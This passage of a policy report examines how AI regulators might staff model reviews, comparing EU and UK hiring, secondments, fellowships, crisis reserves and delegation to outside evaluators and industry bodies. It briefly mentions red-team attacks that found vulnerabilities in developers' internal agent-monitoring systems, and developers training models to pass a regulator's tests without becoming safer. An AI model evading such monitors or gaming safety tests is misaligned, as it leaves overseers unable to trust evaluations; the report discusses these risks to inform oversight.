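The European Commission has mostly answered such criticism by pointing to the quality of its staff and the help they get. Virkkunen told the European Parliament that most of the safety unit has a technical background, particularly in cybersecurity, and that the EU's cybersecurity agency supports the Commission's work in that field. In June the Commission also appointed 60 independent experts to a Scientific Panel for two years, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). These experts can advise the office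 on hard cases, but the office's own staff still have to run them.

The office has started to use its powers. On 24 August it sent developers its first formal requests for information, which Mätzler describes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that wants active enforcement, told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models. That seems sensible. In theory, a unit of 40 with the right mix of skills could manage the illustrative workload of 20 model reviews a year, but the same people also have to read the companies' answers and investigate incidents.

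Voss was still unhappy in the autumn. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) quotes him as saying enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. It also summarises a New York Times investigation that found staffing and budget constraints had hampered enforcement.

### Which differences mattered most?

Britain can pay technical staff more than the EU AI Office, which has to follow fixed pay scales. But The New York Times reports that many of UK AISI's staff gave up packages worth millions of dollars. An extra £50,000 would not have led those people to choose London over Brussels. The higher pay probably matters more to engineers from universities and smaller companies, who have less in savings.

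Britain's larger starting budget explains less than it appears to. UK AISI began with £100 million and the EU AI Office with €46.5 million, according to figures from the Centre for Future Generations that Transformer reported. But the EU office was planning to fill 35 posts in late 2025 and ten months later was still about 15 people short of the total it had expected. A lack of money for salaries doesn't seem to have caused that shortfall, though whether the office gets its next 38 posts depends on the budget.

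Nationality looks more important. An Italian researcher with the right skills can apply to either body, but most Americans, Indians and Chinese can apply only to the British one. Nationality can't be the only reason, however, because UK AISI also found about 160 non-technical staff by August 2025 under much tighter nationality rules. It would help to know how many of its technical staff could have applied to Brussels.

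Location is hard to separate from nationality. London has Google DeepMind's headquarters and a large community of AI researchers, so a recruit may not need to move. Siddhi Pal observed that sought-after Europeans often prefer London or Paris to Brussels. The European Commission could therefore put some of the safety unit in Paris, much as it based its centre for studying algorithms largely in Seville.

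The best evidence on speed comes from the EU. Candidates dropped out while they waited, the EU's AI Office missed its own recruitment plan, and one post stayed empty for 18 months before going to a policy specialist. Britain's advantage was partly political. Ian Hogarth, UK AISI's chair, told Transformer that the government set up the institute to escape much of the usual bureaucracy. The institute also had the backing of Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, so officials elsewhere had a good reason not to delay it.

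UK AISI's research mission probably also helped, though nobody can say by how much. The Italian data protection authority searched for AI experts and failed to find them, but this is only weak evidence that enforcement jobs are harder to fill, because low pay also put candidates off. It would be a better test if Parliament gave UK AISI regulatory powers. If applications then fell while pay and hiring rules stayed the same, the research mission must have mattered a great deal.

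For technical posts, the speed of hiring procedures and nationality rules look like the strongest causes. Mission may matter as much, but its effect is harder to measure. The EU could address both speed and nationality without turning the EU AI Office into a research institute. The European Commission could approve a class of technical posts in advance, as Britain did, and make more use of the citizenship exception in its staff rules. Governments would need to accept a few Americans in the safety unit, and after the Scott Morton affair that may be harder than changing the procedure.

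### What Britain gave up for speed

Open competition is meant to stop ministers from giving jobs to friends. In 2024 the new Labour government faced accusations of cronyism after a handful of people with links to the party got senior civil service posts through exceptions to open competition. *Appointments row* (Brecknell, 2024) reported that the Civil Service Commission reviewed departments' use of exceptions and was "largely satisfied". The commission still told departments to justify exceptions more clearly and challenge them more firmly. A year later, only about half had fully carried out its recommendations.

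The row was not about UK AISI, which advertises many of its jobs and tests applicants' technical skills. The Civil Service Commission counted 4,498 exceptions in 2024–25, about 7 per cent of all civil service appointments, but only the more senior appointees' names are public. If UK AISI became a regulator, a company that lost its licence might well ask how the officials who examined its model got their jobs.

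The temporary terms create more work later. The 15 people on the 2025 list will finish their 24 months during 2027. UK AISI will then have to get approval to extend their appointments, move them into permanent posts or replace them. Losing many senior engineers in the same year would be awkward for an agency with licensing cases in progress.

Britain also depends heavily on people from the companies whose models it tests. UK AISI wanted former employees because they know how the companies work and where to look for problems. But they may share their old employers' assumptions, and someone on a two-year contract may be thinking about the next job. The New York Times reports that the institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, so its staff do not appear to be lenient. This is only partly reassuring, because the institute keeps much of its research private, and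 a licensing official would have to make decisions that could cost a former employer billions.

Early access to models, one of UK AISI's main attractions for recruits, depends on the companies' goodwill. In September 2026 the White House asked frontier developers to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that UK AISI got its access back after 17 days, and warns that the institute can no longer take this access for granted. The EU AI Office has more trouble finding staff, but its access to models doesn't depend on goodwill.

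## Can experts be borrowed from companies and universities?

A government that can't hire an expert may still be able to borrow one through a secondment. The expert works for the government for a limited time while keeping a job elsewhere or the right to return to one. The arrangements below differ in who can take part, who pays and how long the person stays, but in all of them the host office directs the daily work.

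| Arrangement | Who can take part | Who pays | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) posting | Staff of universities, non-profits, national laboratories, and state and local governments | The agency, the lender or both | Two years, renewable once |
| US special government employee | Anyone the agency can appoint, including company staff | The agency, the outside employer or both | Up to 130 days a year |
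| Horizon fellowship | Specialists in AI, biotechnology and similar fields | Horizon, a charity | One or two years |
| Presidential Innovation Fellowship | Senior technologists | The US government | About a year |
| Pentagon industry exchange | Company staff | The company | Three months to two years, extendable to four |
| UK secondment | Staff of any outside organisation | The home employer, often with repayment by the department | Usually up to two years |
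| EU seconded national expert | Mostly officials of member states | The home employer, plus an EU living allowance | Usually up to four years |

### Borrowing under American law

Congress created the IPA programme in 1970 as a talent exchange between federal agencies and other bodies, such as state and local governments, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *IPA Agency and Candidate Guidebook* (2024). The agency and the organisation lending the expert negotiate who pays, so an expert can cost the government nothing. A foundation can also cover the lending organisation's costs.

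*Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025), a report by the Institute for Law & AI, describes the other terms. The expert must have worked for the lender for at least 90 days. They can lead a project but can't supervise federal staff. After four continuous years, they must return to the lender for at least 12 months. Either side can end the posting at any time, so a university could recall its expert in the middle of a licensing review.

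Companies can't lend staff under the IPA, and this exclusion covers public benefit corporations such as Anthropic. OpenAI's eligibility is unclear because it combines a non-profit and a company. METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, would probably qualify.

A posting under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act usually takes three to six months to arrange, and sometimes a year, which is no faster than an ordinary federal hire. Borrowing saves time mainly when the agency and the expert's employer have already signed an agreement.

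Company experts can work for the government as special government employees. An agency gives this status to someone it has appointed by another route if it expects them to work no more than 130 days in the year. Elon Musk had it in 2025. Special government employees can keep drawing their outside salary, even for days they spend on government work, and face somewhat lighter conflict-of-interest rules. An evaluation scientist works about 20 days in the illustrative 30-day review, so one special government employee could in theory take part in six reviews a year.

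Agencies can also appoint outside experts as consultants, unpaid if the expert agrees. But consultants aren't allowed to do work that the agency's regular employees do, or fill in during staff shortages. They could advise a regulator on a new kind of test, but probably couldn't join the team that runs its tests every month.

### Company staff and the Tech Force

Engineers at frontier developers know the most about how companies train and test models. The Pentagon has had its own exchange programme for company staff since 2017, and Mahmood wants Congress to extend it to AI posts across the government. Participants stay on their company's payroll, and the law bars them from seeing trade secrets or other non-public information that would be commercially valuable to their employer.

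That rule would make the exchange almost useless for reviewing models. An engineer from Google DeepMind would have a conflict of interest when reviewing a Google model, and would learn a competitor's secrets when reviewing another company's. The engineer could still help write general testing methods or teach permanent staff how developers work.

The Tech Force also borrows from companies, but on a small scale. About 25 companies, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, joined as partners when it began. They agreed to lend managers, provide training and mentoring, and consider the programme's graduates for jobs. Under the original plan, private-sector managers rather than career officials would lead teams of 30 to 40 people at most large agencies.

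Tech Force recruits have no right of return, only a promise that they will be considered for jobs. A manager on leave can go back only if their company's leave policy allows it. Federal law protects the civilian jobs of military reservists, but no similar protection covers the Tech Force.

A guaranteed job to return to makes a temporary pay cut easier to accept, but it also gives the borrowed manager a reason to stay on good terms with the company. This conflict of interest is limited when the manager is modernising an agency's computers, though the company may want to sell the agency software. It would be more serious at a licensing agency, where the company could be applying for a licence.

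### Secondment in Britain and the EU

British departments can take secondees from companies, universities or charities without an open competition. The secondee stays on the home employer's payroll but must follow civil service rules on conduct. A frontier developer could lend an engineer to UK AISI this way. The institute seems to have relied more on its own two-year appointments, which don't require an outside employer.

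The European Commission borrows experts mainly from public bodies. It can make exceptions for universities and non-profit research organisations, but not for companies that distribute profits. A seconded national expert assists the Commission's officials and can't normally manage them or make commitments on the Commission's behalf alone. The expert must usually be an EU citizen, so secondment does little to ease the nationality limits that already constrain the EU AI Office.

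Borrowing staff from national authorities avoids the financial ties that come with company staff. The more likely worry is national loyalty, for instance if a French official worked on a case against Mistral, the French AI developer. Each loan also takes a specialist from an authority that may need one to enforce other parts of the AI Act.

### Professors and laboratory scientists

Academics are usually easier to use than company staff because most don't have an employer that would need a licence. American agencies can borrow them through the IPA, or appoint them directly for up to 130 working days a year without an agreement with the university. Academics who are appointed directly still need permission to be away. One expert told the Institute for Law & AI that academics can struggle to get leave even with plenty of notice.

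Few academics have worked on a frontier model inside the company developing it. Training one costs far more than a university can afford, so academics mostly study models that companies have already released. A good academic could tell whether an evaluation measures what it is supposed to, but might find it harder to say whether a developer's internal monitoring is unusually weak, because they have never seen another developer's.

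Academics may also depend on the companies for research money or computing. In December 2023, for example, OpenAI announced $10 million in grants for safety research, open to university laboratories among others. Developers also give some researchers free use of their models. Someone who relies on this support might hesitate to recommend refusing the company a licence, so an agency would need to ask each academic about grants, computing credits and consulting work.

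A university can also have indirect ties to AI companies. Ben Buchanan went from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology to the Biden White House on an IPA posting in 2021. Georgetown kept paying his salary and the government repaid it each month, according to records in the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). At the time, the centre got almost all its money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that gave it $97 million between 2019 and 2021. The foundation's main donors were Cari Tuna and her husband, Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round.

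Buchanan helped design the limits on advanced chip exports to China, which Anthropic later supported. He told the newspaper that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. The records show who employed and paid him, but not that a donor influenced his advice. The article itself acknowledges that donors often support people who already agree with them.

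Agencies can also borrow scientists from the national laboratories. Contractors run nearly all the Energy Department's laboratories, so most of the scientists are not federal employees. Many already have security clearances, and some know a great deal about nuclear, chemical or biological hazards. They could serve as the biologist and chemist in a model review, and in a crisis an agency could probably bring them in faster than anyone else.

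The Energy Secretary must approve some of these postings. The Department of Energy's *PF 2026-13 Contractor Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) and Detail Assignments Approval* (2025) changed the procedure last December to improve oversight. The laboratories also have links to developers. In January 2025, for instance, OpenAI agreed to put its models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos.

### The dispute over Horizon fellows

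Fellowships can avoid federal pay scales if a charity pays the fellow. The Horizon Institute for Public Service gives technical specialists about ten weeks of part-time training, helps them find a host office and funds them for one or two years. In 2023 the base salary was $105,000 for most fellows and $70,000 for recent graduates, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Horizon doesn't pay much more because it wants people who would later accept a government salary.

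This is tempting for an agency with little money. Fifty fellows at $105,000 would cost $5.25 million a year before benefits, more than half of CAISSI's annual budget.

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks (summarised in Lazzaro, 2023, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*). Each of the three senators helping Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, on AI legislation had one of these fellows working on AI or a related issue. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had recently proposed AI licensing and had chaired the hearing where Altman offered to recommend regulators. Blumenthal's fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the Defense, State and Homeland Security departments.

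Open Philanthropy committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, and its main donor had a stake in Anthropic. Critics feared that the fellows it funded would steer Congress towards long-term dangers from AI and away from rules that would restrict the companies sooner. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued that fellows shouldn't work on policies in which their funder has an interest, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

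Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder, answered the criticism in his interview with The Chronicle of Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy had incubated the programme and given it almost $3 million for the 2022 class, but he said he had run it independently. He said Horizon took no policy positions, let the fellows and their hosts decide what the fellows worked on, and refused money from anyone who wanted a particular policy in return. Zwetsloot, who had worked at OpenAI as a contractor, added that some former employees of AI companies were quite critical of those companies.

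That last point is fair, and people who leave a company over safety may be its toughest examiners. But a funder that promises not to direct the fellows can still have influence by choosing which kind of expert to support. The reporting established who paid the fellows and where they worked, but it did not identify a provision that a fellow changed to help a donor or an AI company.

The dispute widened in July 2024, when Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, wrote to four federal bodies asking which AI staff they had borrowed. In his letter to the Commerce Department (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024), he doubted that 150 new hires could have done all the work in Biden's AI order and suspected that outsiders had done the rest. He described this as influence by large AI companies, but his examples of outside funding involved two wealthy individuals, Moskovitz and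 former Google head Eric Schmidt.

Cruz's suspicion was hard to check because agencies don't have to report IPA postings to the federal personnel office. According to Axios, congressional auditors found in 2022 that the office did not know how often agencies used the programme. A public list of borrowed staff and who pays them would be an easy improvement.

In 2025, Moskovitz moved his Anthropic stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving that November. He no longer profits personally from the stake, but the charity would still have more to give away if Anthropic did well. Horizon says it takes no corporate or government money, according to a profile by fundsforNGOs.

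Horizon also has more donors than it did in 2022 and depends less on Moskovitz and Tuna. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which draws on tax filings, counts $30.1 million from 11 grantmakers between 2022 and 2024. The couple's foundation, Good Ventures, gave $11.8 million, or 39 per cent. Another $14 million came from two organisations that mostly pass on other people's donations, so the filings don't reveal the original donors.

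The fellowship took applications until August for a group that will start in 2027. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) mentions more than 100 fellows and alumni. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an assessment for donors, reports that everyone who had completed the fellowship stayed in policy or public service. That category could include think tanks, so it doesn't show how many took permanent government jobs. Zwetsloot said in 2023 that fellowships were "not a long-term solution by themselves".

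Fellowships that the US government pays for itself avoid this problem. The Presidential Innovation Fellows programme, for example, places senior technologists in agencies as advisers for a year. The AI and Tech Talent Task Force expected it to have 55 fellows across the whole government in 2024.

### Reserves for a crisis

A government could keep a list of outside experts and call them in when something goes wrong, instead of borrowing them for years. The Institute for Law & AI proposed this in November 2025 for events such as the theft of a model's weights, an AI-assisted cyberattack or a model spreading across networks by itself, any of which might require them within days.

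A proposed National AI Reserve Corps would recruit people from companies, universities, laboratories and non-profits. The government would arrange their security clearances in advance and train them with the relevant agencies, perhaps twice a year. Members would keep their normal jobs until the government called them up as special government employees. They would have job protection like that of military reservists, and their employers could top up their government pay.

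The institute considered basing the corps at the White House, the Energy Department, the Department of Homeland Security or NIST. Each has drawbacks. CAISI, inside NIST, has expertise in AI but few staff and little experience of emergencies. Homeland Security has that experience, but several researchers at frontier developers told the institute they would be less likely to join a programme the department ran.

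The plan also includes standby contracts, under which experts bill only for the hours they work, and a new legal route for hiring company staff in a crisis. To limit the risk of industry influence, the institute suggests keeping assignments short, reporting them to Congress and barring borrowed staff from making policy. It argues that crisis work leaves less room for abuse because it mostly involves well-defined technical problems.

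This seems right for work such as stopping an AI agent from spreading. It is less convincing when the crisis involves a licensed model, because the technical findings may decide whether the developer is fined or loses its licence. The institute acknowledges that a company whose model was involved would benefit from joining the response. Other employers might need their experts during the crisis and refuse to release them.

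Mahmood's Tech Force Reserve, a similar proposal, would let technologists work for the government for up to 130 days a year without leaving their companies, starting with a $100 million Pentagon pilot that would pay for salaries and clearances. But it aims to help the Pentagon use AI, so it does not deal with the conflicts that would arise if reservists regulated AI. The Army tried something like this in June 2025, when it made four technology executives part-time reserve officers, including OpenAI's chief product officer and Meta's chief technology officer.

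Neither reserve could replace a regulator's permanent staff. In the illustrative workload of 20 reviews a year, each review needs five engineers and evaluation scientists, so there are 100 places to fill. If every reservist took part in one review a year, the agency would need 100 of them. It could manage with 17 if each did six reviews, but few companies would give up an engineer for half the year. The agency would also need permanent staff to maintain the tests, keep the evidence and choose which reservists to call.

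### What happens when borrowing becomes routine

The National Science Foundation, which funds much of America's university research, has borrowed academics for decades. These "rotators" help run its grant programmes for a few years and then go back to their universities. They bring recent knowledge of their fields and work alongside permanent staff who know the procedures.

In 2013 the foundation's inspector general calculated that 184 rotators cost about $6.7 million a year more than permanent employees would have, or over $36,000 each. Rotators keep their university pay, which is often higher than the federal rate, and the foundation also covers some of their travel and living costs. In 2018 congressional auditors recommended that the foundation write a strategy for using rotators and evaluate the results. There was still little evidence at that point on whether rotators did the job better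 than permanent staff.

There is better evidence on what rotators bring back to their departments. *Learning by Seconding* (2019), by Christos Kolympiris, Sebastian Hoenen and Peter Klein, found that after a rotator returned, colleagues raised considerably more research money than similar scientists who had no such colleague, probably because the rotator had learned how the foundation judges proposals.

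Inside knowledge does little harm when a borrowed academic uses it to help a department write better grant applications. It would matter more if an engineer went back to a frontier developer knowing which tests the regulator runs and where they are weak. The developer could then train its next model to pass them without making it any safer. General knowledge of the method would be enough for this, even if the engineer leaked no documents.

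Deliberate leaks happen too. Peter Collins, a partner at the accounting firm PwC, advised the Australian Treasury on laws against tax avoidance. He signed confidentiality agreements but passed the government's plans to colleagues, who used them to seek business from the companies the laws would affect. The authorities ended his registration as a tax agent in 2022. Collins was an outside adviser rather than a secondee, but like one he kept his job at a firm that could profit from what he learned.

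The science foundation can also manage conflicts of interest more easily than an AI regulator could, because it deals with many hundreds of universities. A rotator who stands aside from their own university's applications can still handle nearly all the others. If an AI regulator oversaw ten developers, an engineer from one of them would have to stand aside from about a tenth of the cases, and the other nine might object to that engineer seeing their models at all.

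A regulator has a much stronger case for borrowing academics and laboratory scientists than for borrowing developers' employees. The academics and scientists could design tests, supply knowledge of biology or chemistry, and help in an emergency. Developers' employees could teach and advise on general methods, but the regulator should keep them away from individual licensing decisions and the details of its unpublished tests.

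Borrowed experts also take their experience with them when they leave. Frequent rotation keeps an agency's knowledge current, but each departure requires another handover, and an investigation or court case can easily outlast a two-year posting. A permanent specialist working beside each borrowed one could keep the records and defend the findings later. CAISSI's small staff could supervise only a few people this way.

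## Could outside evaluators or an industry-funded body do the work?

Under delegation, the state keeps the legal power to refuse a licence or fine a company, but officials act on the reports of experts who work for an outside organisation. Seconded experts at least work under a government manager. An outside organisation doesn't have to follow federal pay scales or advertise on USAJOBS, and it can hire foreigners, at least for work that needs no security clearance. This makes delegation tempting for a government that has struggled to recruit.

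The main versions differ in who employs the experts and who pays for them.

| Arrangement | Who employs the experts | Who pays | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluator | A non-profit | Donors | METR at Anthropic |
| Paid auditor | An outside company | The developer | Accenture at Anthropic |
| Self-regulatory organisation | A body for the whole industry | Member companies | FINRA, for American brokers |
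| Licensed private regulator | A private body with a government licence | Usually the companies it oversees | Verification organisations in the FRONTIER Act |
| Company delegates | The regulated company | The regulated company | Boeing's engineers |

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders have tested frontier models for several years. OpenAI has given outside teams early versions of its models since GPT-4, but these teams saw little of the company itself. METR went further early this year in a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning they produce before answering. Any of the four companies could have withdrawn, and each had to approve what METR disclosed.

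In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to station outside evaluators inside the company. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started to give access to a team from METR. Six METR employees now have company equipment, desks and about the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic compares them to the examiners regulators place in large banks.

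Anthropic can't stop METR from publishing its findings, but it can require METR to remove information in certain predefined categories. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic also decides what falls within those categories. They include customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, according to a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, provided it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

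Anthropic doesn't pay METR for this work. A Chinese report, IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), adds that METR takes no donations from AI companies or their employees and gets its funding from individuals, charities and government bodies such as UK AISI. Money doesn't seem to be its main constraint. In August METR announced about $71 million in new funding commitments from the previous six months. That is seven times what CAISSI gets in a year, although METR may have to spread the money over several years.

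METR has contradicted a company it was reviewing. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. It published this while Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public, which an evaluator trying to please the company would be very unlikely to do.

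The redactions are a bigger problem. In November 2026 METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR wrote that it could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the material could help other developers move faster. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know roughly where the gaps are.

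A committee of the British House of Commons then asked Anthropic to explain the redactions. In a letter of 4 December, White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, declined to give the committee the full report or the missing information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing. The committee therefore has to trust METR's work. A licensing official who relied on the same report would have to do so too, unless a law gave the official access to everything METR saw.

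In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the blogger SE Gyges (2026) argues that the whole arrangement is close to worthless because METR has too few staff, too many social ties to the companies, and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR acknowledges the ties and works out of a research centre that also hosts some AI company staff. Its public disagreement with Anthropic over the warning threshold, which appeared after Gyges wrote, is some evidence that these ties haven't made it lenient. The objection about authority is harder to answer. Unlike METR, bank examiners work for the state, and a bank can't dismiss them.

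Even a few outsiders can find problems a company has missed. In October, one employee from METR and one from Redwood Research finished three weeks of attacks on OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and reported several new vulnerabilities. In March, METR had reported a similar result after one of its own employees spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems.

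### Evaluators whom the developer pays

Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, will attack Anthropic's new models to find weaknesses, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). That is an average of at least $200 million a year each, or 20 times CAISSI's annual budget.

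Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly. It said that pooled or government money would be better, but neither exists yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Accenture is also a large customer of Anthropic, with the biggest deployment of its coding tool. Losing the contract would barely affect Accenture as a whole, which earns about $70 billion a year, but it might greatly affect Faculty, whose staff will write the reports. No standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it.

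More contracts like this may follow. On 29 September Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Anthropic, one of the signatories, describes the audit promise as a pledge to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. A week of testing by a friendly consultant could arguably satisfy that wording.

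Large developers won't be able to cancel the audits that Illinois will require from 2028, but they may still be able to change auditors. That could give an auditor who wants to keep the work a reason to be lenient. The state could prevent developers from switching by choosing the auditors itself or by making companies keep the same one for a fixed term.

Illinois will also need enough competent auditors by then. If ten developers each hosted a team of six, like METR's at Anthropic, that would take 60 people, a tenth of the 600 or so full-time technical safety researchers counted in 2025. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about the science of evaluation and the independence of evaluators. Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, told a conference in October that evaluators' methods were too inconsistent for easy comparison.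 She also warned that testing a model alone can miss what it does as part of an agent, because the surrounding software can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. Testing the complete agent is still expensive.

### How FINRA works

Many AI companies would prefer a single body to separate contracts. Their usual model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that writes and enforces rules for about 3,200 American brokerage firms. It employs roughly 4,000 people and sets their pay itself. Its chief executive earns many times the salary of the federal official who supervises the industry.

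The law requires brokerage firms that deal with the public to join FINRA. Their fees provide nearly all its income, which exceeds $1 billion a year. FINRA inspects them and can fine a firm or ban a broker from the industry. Its board includes people from brokerage firms, but members from outside the industry must outnumber them.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves most changes to FINRA's rules, inspects its work, hears appeals against its penalties and can remove its officers. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably could not expel a firm until the SEC had reviewed the decision, because a private body shouldn't make the final decision on such a penalty. An industry body that kept a model off the market would probably face the same argument, so a government agency would need people qualified to review that decision.

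FINRA doesn't catch everything either. An internal review in 2009 found that it had received credible warnings about Allen Stanford's multibillion-dollar fraud for years but had not investigated them properly. But FINRA shows that an industry can pay for thousands of competent inspectors, provided the law makes firms join the body that employs them and a public agency can overrule that body.

### From the Hassabis plan to a private standards authority

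On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led, FINRA-style body that would vet frontier AI models and could coordinate a slowdown across the industry if they became too dangerous (Constantin, 2026, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*). He thinks artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work, is probably only a few years away.

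Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. They would take part voluntarily at first. Once the process had been shown to work, developers would have to go through it before releasing a model in the United States, which would make the body something close to a licensing authority.

Hassabis wants most of the money to come from industry, in order "to attract world-class technical talent" and pay for computing power, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Staffing costs support his case. A hundred specialists at industry pay would cost $71 million a year, which is less than $24 million each if three companies shared it, but more than seven times CAISI's present budget.

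Three days after Hassabis published his plan, Bloomberg reported that White House officials were reviewing a similar FINRA-style proposal, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had been involved in developing. The proposal got only as far as a draft executive order, which did not win enough support inside the administration.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic then decided to go ahead without the government. They hoped to launch the body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to a report by The Information relayed in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). The working group had considered several well-known people for chief executive. The body would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and it would certify outside auditors. The September reports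 described no enforcement powers and no plan for how many people it would employ or where it would find them.

The authority would therefore copy FINRA's funding without the features that make FINRA a regulator. Brokers must belong to FINRA to serve the public, but a developer could presumably leave the authority and keep releasing models. FINRA also has thousands of members, so it doesn't depend on keeping any one of them happy. If three companies funded the authority equally, each could cut its budget by a third by leaving.

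Smaller developers worry instead that the authority might become too strong. In September, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the large American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Expensive tests would burden Cohere more than Google, and the authority's founders might write standards that suit their own methods. The charge is speculative while no standards exist, and Gomez has a commercial interest in making it. Requiring a public agency to approve each standard, as the SEC does for brokers, would partly address this concern.

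The authority could still be useful. It could set common rules for incident reports, which developers have lacked, and a regulator could later adopt good private standards instead of writing its own. The authority might also train examiners whom governments could hire. But it could not grant or refuse a licence without a new law, and if a government waited for it to mature, all the best examiners might already work there.

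### Licensed private regulators

A government could instead license several private regulators and let them compete. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out this idea in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would decide what outcomes it wanted, such as a maximum acceptable accident rate, and license regulators that could show how they would achieve them. AI companies would have to buy the services of one regulator, but could choose which.

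Competition is supposed to solve the staffing problem. A private regulator with a better way to test models could charge less or attract more customers, so it would have a reason to invest in tools and pay for good scientists. Officials would only need to know whether the licensed regulators were getting results, not the best way to test a model for biological risks.

Dean Ball, who later advised the Trump White House on AI, proposed a more voluntary system in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Developers could choose whether to join a licensed private body. Those that joined and met its standards would be protected from some lawsuits over harm their users caused. This would give companies a reason to join without legally requiring them to, but some victims would lose the right to sue.

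The FRONTIER Act uses part of this approach for its verification organisations. The new under secretary's office would have to license them with no funding of its own, so finding people to assess the evaluators could be harder than finding the evaluators.

Under any of these schemes, evaluators might compete to be lenient, because a developer that can choose its regulator has a reason to pick the one least likely to delay a product. Hadfield and Clark would have the government monitor results and revoke the licence of any private regulator that let standards slip. Under Ball's plan, a body that lost its licence could presumably no longer protect its members from lawsuits, so developers would have some reason to avoid joining a careless body.

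This answer works best for frequent harms. If one private regulator's customers had twice as many car crashes as another's, officials would notice within months. Catastrophes are much rarer. Suppose a strict regulator's customers had a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophic incident each year and a lenient regulator's had a 3 per cent chance. After five years, the strict regulator would have a 95 per cent chance of a clean record, and the lenient one would have an 86 per cent chance. Officials couldn't tell them apart by waiting for results. They would have to examine the tests themselves, which would require the expertise that the market was supposed to replace.

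### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit-rating agencies, which assess how likely a bond is to be repaid, show what can happen when companies choose and pay their own evaluators. Investors used to buy the ratings, but since the 1970s the companies and banks issuing the bonds have mostly paid for them. Many pension funds and banks could hold certain bonds only if an approved agency had rated the bonds highly, so a good rating worked somewhat like a licence to sell.

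Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled home loans into complicated securities and paid agencies to rate them. A bank could ask several agencies for a preliminary opinion and then hire the most generous. The official Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that in 2006 Moody's gave its top rating to 30 mortgage-related securities every working day. Moody's eventually downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage-related securities it gave that rating in 2006.

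Bad incentives were only one cause. The agencies' models relied on data from a period when house prices had kept rising, a mistake many investors and regulators also made. Supervision was also weak. Congress didn't give the SEC power to register and inspect the agencies until 2006, and the same law barred the SEC from regulating their rating methods.

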